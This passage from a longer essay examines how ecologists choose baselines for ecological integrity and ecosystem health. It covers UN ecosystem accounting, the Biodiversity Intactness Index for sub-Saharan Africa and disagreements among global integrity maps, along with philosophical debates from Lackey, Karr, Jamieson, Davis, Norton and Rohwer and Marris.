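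Canals, reservoirs and heavily altered rivers have their own baseline, "maximum ecological potential", which is the best condition they could reach given the changes people have made. It resembles Stoddard's best attainable condition, and governments review it every six years. A dammed river that the government puts in this category can therefore meet its legal target with fish that would fail the standard for a free-flowing river.

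### Baselines in ecosystem accounts

In March 2021 the UN adopted a standard for recording the extent and condition of ecosystems in much the same way as countries record their economic assets. The United Nations' *System of Environmental-Economic Accounting* converts each measurement to a scale with a favorable level at the top and an unfavorable one at the bottom:

condition = (measured value − unfavorable level) / (favorable level − unfavorable level)

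For natural ecosystems, the United Nations takes the favorable level from the natural state of each type, such as forest or grassland.

The unfavorable level also affects the score. Suppose the favorable level for the stream with 12 species is 20. If the unfavorable level is zero, the score is 60 percent. If it is 8, the number of species that might survive in a drainage ditch, the score is (12 − 8) / (20 − 8), or 33 percent.

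Parkhurst, Standish and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing the books of nature by accounting for ecosystem condition*, tried the standard on abandoned farmland in Western Australia that had been planted with native trees and shrubs ten years earlier. They used a nearby intact eucalypt woodland as the favorable level and fallow cropland as the unfavorable one. Setting every attribute to zero for the unfavorable level would have been unrealistic, because even bare fields have soil nutrients, ants and some plants. On this scale, planting had raised the land's condition from 0 to 50 percent.

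Parkhurst and colleagues also found a problem at the top of the scale. The standard caps values at 100 percent, which treats any excess as harmless. But a woodland of this kind does best with 30 to 70 percent tree cover, and soil with far more nutrients than that of the intact woodland is a sign of leftover fertilizer. When they removed the cap and allowed for thresholds, the improvement fell to 46 percent. The difference is small here but could be larger elsewhere.

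Accountants must also decide how to classify an ecosystem. Parkhurst and colleagues treated the cropland as a collapsed woodland, with a condition of zero. The UN classification has a separate category for intensively used land. An accountant who put the cropland there would record a loss of woodland area, and would no longer judge the cropland's condition by how much it resembled a woodland.

### The 2022 biodiversity framework

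Governments made ecological integrity a worldwide goal in the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework of 2022. Goal A is to maintain, enhance or restore the integrity of all ecosystems by 2050. Target 1 is to bring the loss of the most important areas for biodiversity, including ecosystems of high ecological integrity, close to zero by 2030.

*Reconciling Different Forms of Ecological Integrity* (Mendez Angarita, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) gives the definition used under the Convention on Biological Diversity, the treaty behind the framework. An ecosystem has integrity if it can maintain its structure, composition and functioning within a natural range of variability. This is close to Carter's definition, but it does not specify the period from which to estimate the range. Nor does the framework specify whether an area must do well on all three attributes to meet Target 1. Governments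 therefore have much freedom to decide what to count.

### The Biodiversity Intactness Index

One measure for whole regions is the Biodiversity Intactness Index, which two ecologists introduced for southern Africa in 2005. It estimates how much of a region's original native life remains. Clements, Biggs and colleagues (2025), in *A place-based assessment of biodiversity intactness in sub-Saharan Africa*, give the formula for one square of a map:

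BII = (1/R) × Σ Iₛₖ

R is the number of native species that should occur in the square. Iₛₖ is the abundance of species s under land use k, as a share of its abundance in the baseline. Researchers score a country by averaging the scores of its squares.

Suppose a square of cropland should have four native species, which now have 0.2, 0.5, 0.9 and 1.2 times their original abundance. The average is 0.7, so intactness is 70 percent. Species that thrive on farmland can score above 1, though Clements and colleagues cap the score at 2. Eclipsing can therefore occur here too, because a species that has doubled in abundance cancels out one that has disappeared.

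The baseline is the abundance each species had around 1700, before colonial and industrial society transformed the land. Almost no population data exist from that time, so researchers use large, remote protected areas as a stand-in where necessary. Clements and colleagues accept that some species had already declined by 1700. If hunters had halved a species' population by then and its numbers have held steady since, the species counts as fully intact.

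### Sub-Saharan Africa in 2025

Even for the present, field data are too scarce to calculate the index for most African species. Clements and colleagues instead used estimates from 200 people who knew the region's plants and animals, including researchers, park rangers and field guides. The estimates cover nine kinds of land use and about 45,000 plant and 5,400 land vertebrate species, grouped by how they respond to people.

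The experts first worked alone, each giving about 155 estimates on average. They then met to discuss the anonymous combined results and had a week to revise their own estimates. The organizers did not ask them to agree. On average, ten experts assessed each combination of species group and land use. Clements and colleagues averaged the estimates and applied them to maps of land use and species.

The region keeps an estimated 76 percent of its original abundance, plus or minus 14 percentage points. The figure is 71 percent for vertebrates and 79 percent for plants. Rwanda (48 percent) and Nigeria (53 percent) are the least intact countries, and Namibia and Botswana (both 87 percent) are the most intact.

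| Land use | Share of the region | Intactness |
|---|---|---|
| Strictly protected | 6% | 95% |
| Unprotected, largely untransformed | 80% | 79% |
| Cropland | 14% | 48% |
| Tree crops | under 1% | 43% |
| Settlements | under 1% | 34% |
| Timber plantations | under 1% | 29% |

The second row may matter most for policy. About 84 percent of the region's remaining native life is in unprotected rangeland and forest, where people live and graze animals. The high figure for protected land is less informative because protected areas helped define the baseline.

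The overall figure does not show the very large losses among big animals. Large plant-eaters have fallen to between 20 and 52 percent of their original abundance, depending on the group, while grasses and other small plants that tolerate disturbance remain at 90 percent or more. Each species counts equally, and there are few species of large mammals. In a square with 10 large mammal species at 30 percent and 90 other species at 85 percent, intactness would be 79.5 percent. If all the large mammals died out, it would fall only to 76.5 percent.

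The margin of 14 points reflects disagreement among the experts, so it would not reveal a mistake they all shared. More than half of the experts had experience in southern Africa and only about a quarter in West Africa. Clements and colleagues checked the results against the international Red List of threatened species and found that species at greater risk had lower intactness, as expected, but the Red List also relies on expert opinion.

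An earlier global model, which predicts intactness from pressures such as land use and population density, puts the region at 84 percent, 8 points from the experts' figure. The two differ more on Nigeria and Rwanda, which the model puts above 90 percent, among the most intact countries in the region. The experts' figures are more believable, because both countries have a larger share of their land under crops than any other country in the study. Until researchers replace or correct the global model, a government could cite a measure with the same name to report that its country had lost either less than a tenth of its native life or about half.

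### Nine maps of the same land

Mendez Angarita and colleagues compared nine global maps of ecological integrity, including that global model. Five measure structure, mainly by the absence of roads, farms, towns and other human pressures, and four measure composition, meaning which species remain and in what numbers. They found no usable global map of function. They classified the land on each map as having high integrity or not, using the map-makers' own thresholds where these existed.

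About 73 percent of the world's land has high integrity on at least one of the nine maps, almost half on at least two, and almost 30 percent on four or more. Less than 1 percent has high integrity on all nine. In the Congo Basin, the composition maps generally show high integrity, while the structure maps miss much of it.

The maps disagree partly because their makers defined the task differently. One map, "last of the wild", includes only the ten largest undisturbed blocks of each major habitat type in each part of the world, and only those larger than 10,000 square kilometers. A perfectly preserved forest half that size cannot appear on it, and so cannot count toward the land on which all nine maps agree. For two other maps, Mendez Angarita and colleagues had to choose thresholds that they call arbitrary, though they also tested alternatives. The 1 percent figure therefore partly reflects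 the strictest definitions and should not be read as the share of the planet still intact.

The figure of 73 percent is not a good estimate either, because it includes any place that at least one map rates as high in integrity, however generous that map is. The global intactness model counts land as high in integrity if it keeps at least 90 percent of its original abundance, and by the model's estimates Rwanda's average is above that level. Every country larger than 100 square kilometers except Malta, Moldova, Ireland and Singapore has at least a tenth of its land rated as high in integrity by one map or another. Mendez Angarita and colleagues recommend using several maps together and checking them against local surveys.

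Even if all the maps agreed, they could all be wrong in the same way, since each relies partly on data about human pressure. *Ecological integrity and conservation challenges in a rapidly changing Arctic* (Trammell, Carlson and colleagues, 2022) describes an assessment that rated 95 percent of Alaska "very high" for intactness. Its baseline was land free of roads, mines, logging and invasive species, and most of Alaska has few of these. The Arctic is warming more than twice as fast as the world as a whole, permafrost is thawing, wetlands are draining, and fires are becoming larger and more frequent, but none of this lowers the rating. A map that compared Alaska with its own permafrost and vegetation of a century ago would probably rate much of the state lower.

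## Whether the choice of baseline is arbitrary

A better map of Alaska or the Congo Basin would still need a baseline, and some critics argue that nothing in nature settles which one to use. Their argument has four steps:

1. An ecosystem has integrity to the extent that it resembles a baseline.
2. Every place has had many past states and could have many others.
3. No ecological fact shows which of these states is the right baseline.
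4. So when ecologists call a departure from their baseline "degradation", they are expressing a preference.

Wild horses show why the third step is plausible. Horses died out in North America at the end of the Pleistocene, the epoch of the ice ages, and Europeans later brought their own. Today's wild horses are an invasive alien species if the baseline is the continent that Columbus reached, but close substitutes for a lost native if it is the continent of 13,000 years ago. Davis (2024) uses this example in a philosophy thesis, *What Should Conservation Aim For?*, and reports that advocates of the earlier date accuse others of "post-Columbian bias". Fossils can show when horses lived in a place, but not which date should be the baseline.

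Once someone has chosen a baseline date, facts matter a great deal. On the island of São Tomé, conservationists considered eradicating a snake, the cobra-preta, because they thought Portuguese settlers had introduced it. Genetic and historical evidence then showed that it was a native species found nowhere else.

### Arbitrary, value-dependent or hidden

The argument conflates three complaints. A choice of baseline is arbitrary if the reasons for it are no better than the reasons for the alternatives. It depends on values if those reasons include views about what is good or important. It hides values if people present it as purely factual.

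A choice can depend on values without being arbitrary or hidden. A town that lowers the speed limit outside a school puts children's safety above drivers' time. It can support the decision with evidence about stopping distances, and everyone knows why it acted. A baseline can also be chosen for convenience. The Living Planet Index starts in 1970 because earlier data are scarce, and this does no harm unless readers treat the wildlife levels of 1970 as the target.

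The fourth step of the argument therefore does not follow from the third. Ecology alone may not be enough to choose a baseline, but combining it with the law, or with a view about what people owe other species, might give us good reasons to choose one. To show that the choice is arbitrary, a critic would have to establish that those reasons are no better than the reasons for a different baseline.

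### Lackey's case against "normative science"

Robert Lackey, a fisheries scientist who helped run an EPA research laboratory until 2008, is mainly concerned with hidden values. He uses the term "normative science" for information that scientists produce or present on the assumption, usually unstated, that one policy is preferable. In *Values, Policy, and Ecosystem Health* (2001), he asks readers to imagine a pristine woodland, a housing subdivision and an industrial complex on the same site. Almost everyone would call the woodland the healthiest. He thinks this shows that people already assume less altered land is better.

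Lackey (2009), in *Is Science Biased Toward Natural?*, made the same complaint about integrity. He accepted that one can define it in purely descriptive terms, by the presence of native species. But "integrity" sounds like a virtue, so people who hear that a river has lost it will conclude that something bad has happened. He wanted to remove "degradation", "health" and "impoverishment" from the scientific literature, though he later wrote that such words are fine in management. There he described 5,000 acres of public old-growth forest that an agency might clear for a wind farm, and denied that science could show either use to be preferable. Lackey (2025), in *How Do Scientists Lead People into the Trap*, still holds this view and calls the selection of a restoration target "inherently political".

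Lackey is right about the word. If Karr had called his score the Index of Likeness to Undisturbed Streams, the scores would have been the same, but fewer people would have mistaken a low one for proof of harm. Karr would still have had to choose a baseline, though, and Lackey does not show that all baselines are equally good.

Lackey's wind farm test also does not show that the choice of baseline is arbitrary. Physiology alone cannot show that a patient is better off without a tumor, yet nobody concludes that cancer medicine is arbitrary. But almost all patients want to be rid of their tumors, whereas people disagree about forests and wind farms, or about salmon and hydroelectric dams. A scientist who uses evaluative words in those disputes is taking a side. Lackey recommends leaving the choice to society, which raises the question of whose preferences count. He notes that the neighbors of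 a national forest may want something different from voters several time zones away, although the forest belongs to all of them.

### Karr's reply

Karr replied to Lackey's 2009 article in *Natural: A Benchmark, Not a Bias* (2009), which appeared alongside it. Karr argued that integrity is a standard for comparison, much as normal body temperature is for a doctor, and does not set a goal for every place on Earth. An agency can therefore record that a reservoir has little integrity without wanting to remove the dam.

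This is a good partial answer, and it fits Karr's earlier view that a farm may be healthy without integrity. But he also defended the word by quoting a dictionary's definition of integrity as "an unimpaired condition". To impair something is to make it worse, so the definition reintroduces the judgement that Lackey objected to.

Karr then argued that preferring natural conditions is often a conclusion from evidence. Portland, Oregon, gets its water from the Bull Run watershed, which federal rules had protected from logging. In the 1950s a forester allowed timber cutting, partly for an expected $1 million in revenue. Heavy rain in the 1990s washed soil from the logged land and its roads into the city's reservoirs, and Portland had to shut off the supply temporarily. The logging clearly did more harm than good, but the harm was the loss of clean drinking water, not the departure from a natural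 state. The reservoirs had also altered the watershed, and Portland valued them.

His defense of native species has a similar gap. He cites estimates that alien species threaten about 40 percent of the species on the U.S. endangered list and cost the country about $120 billion a year. These are strong reasons to control zebra mussels and feral pigs, but they don't justify deducting points for every alien plant or fish, since Karr himself says that not all alien species are invasive.

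Karr's appeal to the law is a better reply to Lackey. Lackey wants the public, not scientists, to choose the goals, and legislatures in the United States, Canada and Europe have passed laws to protect living systems, some of which name integrity as the aim. A biologist who measures a river's departure from natural conditions under such a law is carrying out a public decision. But these laws leave much of the decision open. The Clean Water Act does not define integrity, so scientists and officials have had to choose the reference sites and dates.

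### How to stop hiding the values

In *Does environmental science crowd out non-epistemic values?*, Gillette, Inkpen and DesRoches (2021) address Lackey's complaint. ("Non-epistemic" values are social, ethical and political ones, as opposed to scientific standards such as accuracy.) They distinguish between a method that commits its users to certain values and one that prevents people from discussing values at all. They argue that the concept of ecosystem health is flexible enough to fit many values, but that this flexibility makes it easy to exploit.

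Their example is Shell's plan to dump the Brent Spar, an old oil platform, at sea. In 1995 two scientists argued in *Nature* that the metals on board would resemble those around hot vents on the ocean floor and might feed the local ecosystem. If health means a greater capacity for cycling nutrients, sinking the platform could have made the seabed healthier. Someone who heard only that conclusion would not know it depended on a contestable definition of health.

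Gillette and colleagues want scientists to keep the concept but be open about the value judgements behind it. Rohwer and Marris (2021), in *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable*, would drop integrity and have conservationists state their specific reasons for protecting a place. An agency that keeps using integrity scores could at least print the baseline beside each score and explain why it chose that one. This would deal with Lackey's main complaint, but it would not ensure that the agency's reason was a good one.

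### Jamieson's doubts and Sagoff's defense

Karr's comparison with body temperature assumes that doctors have a neutral standard of health. The philosopher Dale Jamieson (1995) had already questioned this in *Ecosystem Health: Some Preventive Medicine*. German doctors treat low blood pressure that American doctors consider a sign of good health, and even normal body temperature differs between societies. Jamieson argued that environmentalists who hoped to make their goals look objective by calling them "health" had borrowed a less objective idea than they supposed. He did not think that human health is just a convention, since some people are plainly ill by any standard.

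Jamieson also asked whose preferences are at stake. A sick friend usually dislikes being sick, which gives other people a reason to help. An ecosystem has no preferences about its state, so the only preferences at stake are those of the people and other creatures who care about it. Many people have good reasons to dislike a clear-cut forest, and Jamieson thought that calling the forest "diseased" adds little to those reasons. It may even do harm by suggesting that the problem is for experts to solve rather than a conflict over how people live.

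Preferences about ecosystems also change. European colonists in Australia, New Zealand and North America replaced native plants and animals with familiar ones from home. People from green, wet regions often find deserts ugly, and people from the desert may dislike dense greenery. Jamieson could imagine a future public enjoying mixtures of native and alien species as much as many people enjoy multicultural cities.

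Jamieson did not conclude from this that the choice between ecosystems is arbitrary. He rejected the assumption that a value must be either part of the world itself or a mere private taste. People can give each other reasons for valuing a marsh, and some values become objective, in his sense, as a community builds its life around them. J. Baird Callicott, another philosopher, objected that slavery would then have been objectively good in ancient Greece. Jamieson replied that a value's standing in a society does not make it wrong to oppose that value. His reply leaves room for criticizing slavery, but it also implies that a baseline is not justified merely because it is widely accepted.

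Mark Sagoff, also a philosopher, defended integrity without claiming that ecology requires it. He distinguished managing nature to increase its long-run benefits to people from protecting it against human damage, and found little evidence for the popular belief that the two go together. He argued that society may still want to protect nature for ethical and cultural reasons, and that ecologists may legitimately help by describing what there is to protect. In his view, health and integrity are "privative" qualities. Like being unbroken, they consist in the absence of something, in this case human injury.

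A town that preserves a medieval church does something similar. The town does not have to show that the church is more useful than a parking garage, and historians can still say which parts are original. Sagoff's defense makes the values behind integrity explicit and gives a reason for choosing a baseline without human damage. But it depends on a culture agreeing on what it wants to keep, and on a way to tell damage from other kinds of human influence.

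### Why human change should count and natural change should not

Suppose lightning burns 1,000 hectares of forest and a careless camper burns 1,000 hectares next to it. The same kinds of tree die and the same plants grow back. If integrity means freedom from human disturbance, only the camper's fire reduces it.

Biologists who want to know what people have done to a river have to separate human effects from those of droughts and floods. People can also be held responsible for what they do, so a law can forbid campfires but not lightning. These are good reasons to monitor and regulate human effects, but neither shows that the camper's side of the forest is in worse condition.

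Human changes are also often larger or faster than natural ones, and species may not have time to adapt. This does bear on the forest's condition. But if size and speed cause the damage, an equally large and fast natural change ought to count as well. Not every slow change is a loss, either. Davis points out that lakes often fill with nutrients and plants without human help, and that some became wetlands and bogs that people may now value.

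Davis finds two values behind the preference for nature, and they can conflict. One is non-intervention, or letting a place develop without human control. The other is continuity with the place's past before significant human disturbance. In Yellowstone National Park, someone who values continuity may favor bringing back wolves, as the philosopher Holmes Rolston did, while a strict non-interventionist would let the elk multiply. Non-interventionists would also leave abandoned European farmland alone, but researchers have linked the end of farming there to declines in many farmland birds.

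Fires lit by Indigenous people are the hardest case for anyone who counts all human influence against integrity. Imagine a valley that would burn about every 60 years from lightning alone. For thousands of years its inhabitants burned it about every ten years, and for the past century the government has put out every fire. Under a baseline without people, the burning counts as a disturbance and the inhabitants' departure might even count as the start of a recovery, but the end of burning is a loss if the baseline includes the inhabitants.

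California may be a real example. Sudden oak death has killed an estimated 5 to 10 million trees there. In *Ecological Historicity, Functional Goals, and Novelty in the Anthropocene*, Desjardins, Donhauser and Barker report that researchers very rarely found infected trees in areas that had burned since 1950. They suggest that Indigenous Californians may have shaped these forests by burning them regularly, which would make putting out fires a more drastic change than it appears. The link between fire and the disease is only a correlation so far. If it holds, it is a reason to let the forests burn, whoever or whatever starts the fires.

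Ecologists who include Indigenous burning in the baseline can no longer say that human influence reduces integrity simply because it is human. They could argue that native species have had time to adjust to a very old practice, but then they must say how old a practice has to be, since sheep have grazed the Welsh hills for at least a thousand years. They could treat Indigenous people as part of nature and later settlers as outside it, but that would repeat an insulting division between "primitive" and "civilized" peoples. Davis, following the philosopher Val Plumwood, connects that division with the habit of setting humans apart from nature. It seems better to judge burning by its effects on the forest and by what it means to the people who practice it, and later land uses in the same way.

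### Whether anything goes without a historical baseline

Some ecologists worry that giving up historical baselines would be worse than keeping imperfect ones. They warn that the term "novel ecosystem" gives companies a "license to trash nature", because a company could replace a forest with something else and point to the services the new ecosystem provides. Desjardins and colleagues call this the "anything goes" problem and regard it as serious, partly because something like it already happens. Shell's Canadian company promised $2 million over ten years to help offset the land disturbed by its mines, mostly by protecting forest elsewhere. There is no agreed way to tell whether the protected forest makes up for the damage.

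Desjardins and colleagues first reply that a replacement ecosystem should match the original in more than one function. A plantation may store as much carbon as the forest it replaced, so it would pass if carbon were the only test. They would also require it to match the forest in how dead matter decays, how water moves and how often disturbances occur. These processes depend on each other, so fewer replacements would pass. George Gann, lead author of the Society for Ecological Restoration's standards, gives a similar warning about carbon in Mongabay's *Updated standards make the case for restoration* (2026). The third edition of the standards still stresses the conservation of native ecosystems.

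Path dependence narrows the choice further, because an ecosystem's present state depends on the order and timing of past events. Suppose a flood clears several identical patches of ground, and the same ten plant species can reach all of them. If grasses arrive first in one patch and shrubs in another, the two may end up with different communities. A manager who plants all ten species at once may get neither community. Some targets are therefore unattainable, and some old ecosystems would be nearly impossible to rebuild once lost.

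Path dependence is a good reason to be cautious about destroying old ecosystems, but it also weakens the claim that history reveals the one right state for a place. If the order of arrival was partly chance, the community that Europeans found in 1492 was one of several that the same land could have supported.

Desjardins and colleagues acknowledge that function and history rule out many options without selecting one, and that people have to choose among the remaining options based on their values. They think historical goals hide the role of values. People who agree to restore the forest of 1800 have a complete list of what to aim for, so they don't need to discuss why anything on it is valuable. By contrast, people who aim for good functioning have to discuss which functions are good, and for whom.

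Their own suggestion comes from virtue ethics, which asks what people need in order to live well. They compare a good environment to good friends: people need both, and not every environment or friend will do. One criterion is continuity between people's lives and the place where they live. This excludes a landscape that a company has stripped for profit, but it helps less when two groups have serious but different ideas of a good life in the same place.

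### What counts as normal, and as the same ecosystem

Davis argues that even the accounts of ecosystem health that look most factual involve values. On one such account, an ecosystem is healthy if its processes are statistically normal for a group of similar systems, called a comparison class. The River Wye in Britain suffers from algae that feed on sewage and chicken manure. The river looks abnormal compared with cleaner rivers but normal compared with others that have the same problem. Davis concludes that only values can justify comparing it with the cleaner ones.

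This goes a little too far. Someone who wants to know what manure does to a river has to compare it with rivers that receive none, whether or not she objects to the algae, just as a drug trial needs patients who do not take the drug. The question determines the comparison class. But the comparison shows only what the manure has changed. To call the change a disease, she also needs a view about what is good, which she cannot get from what is normal, since, as Davis remarks, the average exam result is not the best.

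Sfara and El-Hani (2023) tried to define ecosystem health without a comparison class. On their account, an ecosystem is healthy if its living parts do what it needs to maintain itself, as when decomposers return nutrients to the plants that will later feed them. Davis objects that we cannot tell whether an ecosystem has maintained itself without knowing its identity conditions, meaning which changes it could undergo and still be the same ecosystem.

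In the hills of mid-Wales, grazing sheep preserve the heather moor by keeping trees from growing. Whether they maintain the ecosystem or damage it depends on whether the baseline is the moor or the forest that grazing has suppressed. The charity Rewilding Britain wanted most of the sheep removed. Many local people objected, and one farmer accused the charity of trying to create a "Pleistocene park". They valued the moor as a working landscape and wanted to protect the Welsh language, which is especially common in sheep-farming communities. A pollen record could show when the forest disappeared, but both sides could accept the date and still disagree about which baseline to use.

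Davis proposes that an ecosystem is healthy if it can maintain a valuable structure and way of functioning, and if people have assigned that value through inclusive deliberation. This explains why the Wye seems an easy case. Hardly anyone wants a smelly river with few fish, so people do not notice that they are making a value judgement, as they do in Wales, where they disagree.

The deliberation requirement is less convincing. Davis accepts that deliberation can go wrong, so a fair and inclusive meeting could approve a state that is not valuable. Its approval therefore cannot be what makes a state valuable. A river full of dead fish would presumably be unhealthy even if nobody had met to discuss it. Deliberation seems more useful as a way for an agency to choose a baseline and defend it in public than as part of the definition of health.

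### Svenning's redefinition of integrity

Climate change gives ecologists another reason to reconsider historical baselines, because a restored forest may not survive the new conditions. Some models suggest that novel ecosystems could cover more than half of the world's land by 2100. Groner, Peeters and Shachak (2026), in *Ecological Integrity of Hybrid Ecosystems in the Anthropocene*, connect integrity in partly managed ecosystems with self-organization, the patterns that arise from local interactions between living things and their surroundings. The commentary *Is restoration chasing ghosts?* quotes and explains a full redefinition of integrity that the ecologist Jens-Christian Svenning offered the same year.

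Svenning's definition has two parts. Functional integrity is an ecosystem's capacity to sustain and renew the core processes on which biodiversity depends, such as plant growth, natural disturbances, feeding relationships and the movement of species. Evolutionary heritage continuity means that a realm, a region of roughly continental size, keeps the long-resident species and lineages whose loss would reduce the world's biodiversity. An ecosystem can meet both conditions "even as composition and functioning change through time", so it does not need to match a list of the species that once lived there.

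The definition makes the problem of Indigenous burning easier to handle because it does not refer to people. A fire counts for or against integrity depending on how it affects the forest's processes and species, regardless of who lit it. For the same reason, an alien species does not lower integrity just by being present, and a natural event such as a volcanic eruption would lower it if it permanently destroyed those processes.

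The definition still assumes that biodiversity should persist and that old lineages have a claim that newcomers lack. Many people share these values, but someone who cares mainly about timber or flood control might not. The definition also gives more weight to global losses than to local ones. If a stream lost a darter species that was safe in a hundred other streams, the loss might not affect evolutionary continuity, though the stream's score on Karr's index would fall and local people might miss the fish.

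Applying the definition also depends on history. To decide whether a forest's fires are frequent enough, an ecologist needs to know what frequency its species require, and the most likely evidence is how often the forest burned in the past. The term "long-resident" needs a time limit as well. Horses lived in North America until the end of the Pleistocene and were then absent for about ten thousand years, so whether the wild herds belong to the continent's heritage still depends on how someone treats that gap.

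## Whether an ecosystem can have integrity or health at all

People who argue about baselines usually agree that an ecosystem can be healthy or whole. Some critics deny this because they regard forests and lakes as only loose collections of living things.

### Health without an organism

Suter, who also objected to composite scores, argued in a 1993 paper that health is a property of organisms and that ecosystems, not being organisms, do not have it. According to Soderlund, members of a review panel were still disagreeing about the paper almost twenty years later. Soderlund accepts Suter's argument but thinks the health metaphor is still useful for talking to the public.

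Most ecologists now accept that ecosystems are not organisms. An animal keeps its temperature and blood chemistry steady through strong internal feedback, while an ecosystem has weak, passive controls at best. Natural selection has also shaped a wolf's organs in ways that help wolves survive and breed. Mark Sagoff, whom *A Defense of Integrity as a Conservation Concept* (Scoville, 2016) quotes at length, argues that no such force arranges plants and animals into communities.

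Suter's premise that only organisms can be healthy is easier to doubt, since people also speak of healthy teeth and healthy economies. But teeth can be judged by how well they serve an animal, and an economy by people's rough idea of what they want from it. The premise is more plausible if it means that health requires a standard of doing well. A wolf does well if it survives and reproduces, but it is unclear what doing well would mean for a lake.

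Philosophers who study ecological functions face a similar problem. *Why the liberality criterion is dysfunctional for theories of ecological function* traces one theory of function to Wright's work in 1973. On this theory, a heritable trait has a function if natural selection favored it for the advantage it gave. An acacia's thorns, for example, could have the function of deterring browsing animals. But a forest does not inherit its traits from a parent forest, so on this theory the forest as a whole has no function.

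Rapport replied that critics like Suter had taken a metaphor literally. A biologist can borrow a doctor's methods without believing that a lake is an organism. In 1961, for example, the ecologist W. T. Edmondson proposed that sewage was the main cause of the excess nutrients in Lake Washington, next to Seattle. The water improved greatly after the sewage was diverted, confirming his diagnosis.

Rapport quotes two ecologists, Kelly and Harwell, who thought the difference between ecosystems and organisms still mattered in practice. If ecosystems really were superorganisms, they wrote, a few key components would reflect the state of the whole, and predictions could be as reliable as those from a human check-up. Doctors have also examined millions of similar bodies, whereas there is only one Baltic Sea. Rapport conceded that ecosystems rarely have enough counterparts to establish what is normal,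 though some regions have enough lakes to do so. He also noted that David Schindler, who had acidified lakes experimentally, wrote in 1987 that it might take years to tell slight damage from natural variation. By 1990 Schindler was confident that long-term data could separate the two.

These examples answer the objection about diagnosis, but they do not explain why a change counts as an illness, since the algae in Lake Washington thrived on sewage. Rapport accepted that an abnormal ecosystem is not necessarily unhealthy. He judged its health by whether the abnormality had made it dysfunctional and reduced what it provided to people. He also required that a healthy ecosystem be able to maintain and repair itself, so that society could not call just any state healthy.

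One of Rapport's own examples tests this standard. The lower Great Lakes now have a fish community dominated by introduced salmon, alewife and smelt, and it seems to sustain itself. Rapport asked whether people would consider it healthy, but did not answer. An angler who likes salmon might say yes, and nothing about the lakes would show that the angler was wrong.

### A sick carburetor in an ambulance

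The American philosopher Bryan Norton thought that ecosystems could be healthy or sick without having any good of their own. In *Objectivity, Intrinsicality and Sustainability* (1995), he responded to the philosopher James Lindemann Nelson. The two agreed that "healthy" both describes an ecosystem and evaluates it. But Nelson pointed out that a mechanic can call a carburetor sick without implying that anyone has a moral duty toward it. Nelson concluded that a sick ecosystem can give people such a duty only if the ecosystem has a good of its own.

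Norton asked readers to imagine the carburetor in a Red Cross ambulance full of wounded children. The driver has an urgent duty to the children to get it working, although the carburetor itself has no interests. In the same way, people may owe it to each other and to future generations to keep an ecosystem working. Turning the Chesapeake Bay into a "liquid highway" might benefit shipping companies, but it would harm the watermen who have traditionally made their living from the bay.

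Norton called the analogy with medicine "methodological, not ontological", meaning that conservationists can work as doctors do even though ecosystems are not like patients. He described ecosystems as layered processes rather than single objects, and said he had no idea what would count as evidence that a process could own a value.

Norton's other example, plant disease, is less helpful. Botanists call a wheat plant sick without treating it as a person, but wheat is an organism, and rust harms it whatever the farmer wants. The carburetor, which has no good of its own, is a better comparison, but a designer gave it a function. Nobody designed the Chesapeake Bay, so people who call it sick have to supply the standard themselves. *Can Ecosystems Malfunction?*, written by an environmentalist, argues that admitting this makes for better environmental arguments than pretending the purposes are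 nature's.

Norton's own example shows a weakness in his defense. The driver can repair the carburetor or replace it. Likewise, if a wetland matters only because it cleans a town's water, a treatment plant that cleans it equally well could replace the wetland. Scoville raises this problem for any purely practical defense of nature. He considers it a dangerous fantasy that technology will replace everything people need from nature, and he expects that many poor people would not get the substitutes. Still, he does not want the whole case for protecting ecosystems to depend on the current limits of technology.

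### Rohwer and Marris's argument against integrity

Integrity does not depend on a comparison with medicine. A wall or a manuscript can have integrity, and neither was ever alive. But each is a whole that can lose a part. In *Ecosystem integrity is neither real nor valuable*, the philosopher Yasha Rohwer and the environmental writer Emma Marris deny that ecosystems are wholes of this kind. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

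1. Only a whole can have integrity.
2. Ecosystems change so much across space and time that their connections, even those between species that evolved together, are fleeting on the geological scale.
3. Ecosystems seem whole only because human lives are short and historical records are shallow.
4. So ecosystems are not the kind of thing that has integrity.
5. When people speak of ecological integrity, they typically care about diversity, complexity, or a cultural connection with an ecosystem they love.
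6. So conservationists should name those values and retire the word.

Fossils support the second premise. Roy and colleagues reviewed evidence of short, sharp swings in climate during the Pleistocene. Species moved in response, and the makeup of communities kept changing. *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems* quotes a similar finding, that few if any of today's land communities existed in their present form 10,000 years ago.

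Fossils suggest that many species in a community can separate and join new neighbors, which a wolf's liver and lungs cannot do. This looseness is better evidence against the idea that a community is a whole than the fact that communities don't last, since a wolf lives for only a few years and is still a whole.

Even loosely organized ecosystems have some structure. Some flowers depend on particular bees, and food webs are almost always pyramid-shaped because less energy is available at each step up the food chain. Lean and Sterelny (2016) take a middle position, in which communities are typically "quasi-systems", with strong interactions and some lasting structure. If they are right, ecosystems can be whole to different degrees, and a coral reef may be more of a whole than roadside weeds.

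In his reply in *Doubts about integrity and stability of ecosystems*, J. Baird Callicott points out that human communities are not stable either. A village may have lost every family that lived there in 1700 and still be a community that a new reservoir could destroy. The comparison is helpful, although a village holds together partly because villagers know they belong to it, and trout have no such knowledge about their ecosystem.

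Timescale also matters. Scoville agrees that ecosystems are products of chance and have no built-in goal, such as balance or greater complexity. But he thinks communities are quite enduring over a century or so, the period he considers most relevant to conservation. A plan to protect a forest for the next fifty years can therefore make sense even though the forest will be different in 10,000 years.

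### What people mean by integrity

Even if ecosystems are wholes to some degree, Rohwer and Marris may be right that people who defend integrity care about something else. Integrity in Karr's sense differs from diversity, as the lake with two non-native fish species showed. It also doesn't require much complexity or human affection, since an unvisited salt marsh with few species could fully match its baseline.

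These cases do not refute them, because their claim is about what people value, not what an index measures. Refuting it requires a reason for protecting integrity that is missing from their list, and Scoville offers several. Little-altered places show how nature works in a region, which helps people judge the condition of the land they use. They also give wild animals room to live in their own way. Finally, he values contact with a world that people did not make and that is not "for" anything.

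These seem to be real additions to the list. But someone who wants wolves to have room can say so without mentioning integrity, as Rohwer and Marris recommend. They also complain that appeals to integrity often don't account for the value lost when an ecosystem changes. If a stream's score falls from 50 to 40, for example, people who live nearby still don't know whether they have lost anything they cared about.

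### Measurable and useful, but perhaps not real

Karr, Larson and Chu (2021), in *Ecological integrity is both real and valuable*, defended the concept by pointing to its results. Biologists have used it to develop monitoring methods that now work on every continent except Antarctica. Ecological integrity is also a goal in law, and the concept gives scientists, officials and the public a common way to talk about living systems. The paper's main example is the Scioto River in Ohio, which improved greatly between 1979 and 2017. As many as 70 fish species could again be found near Columbus, including some that had been absent for more than a century.

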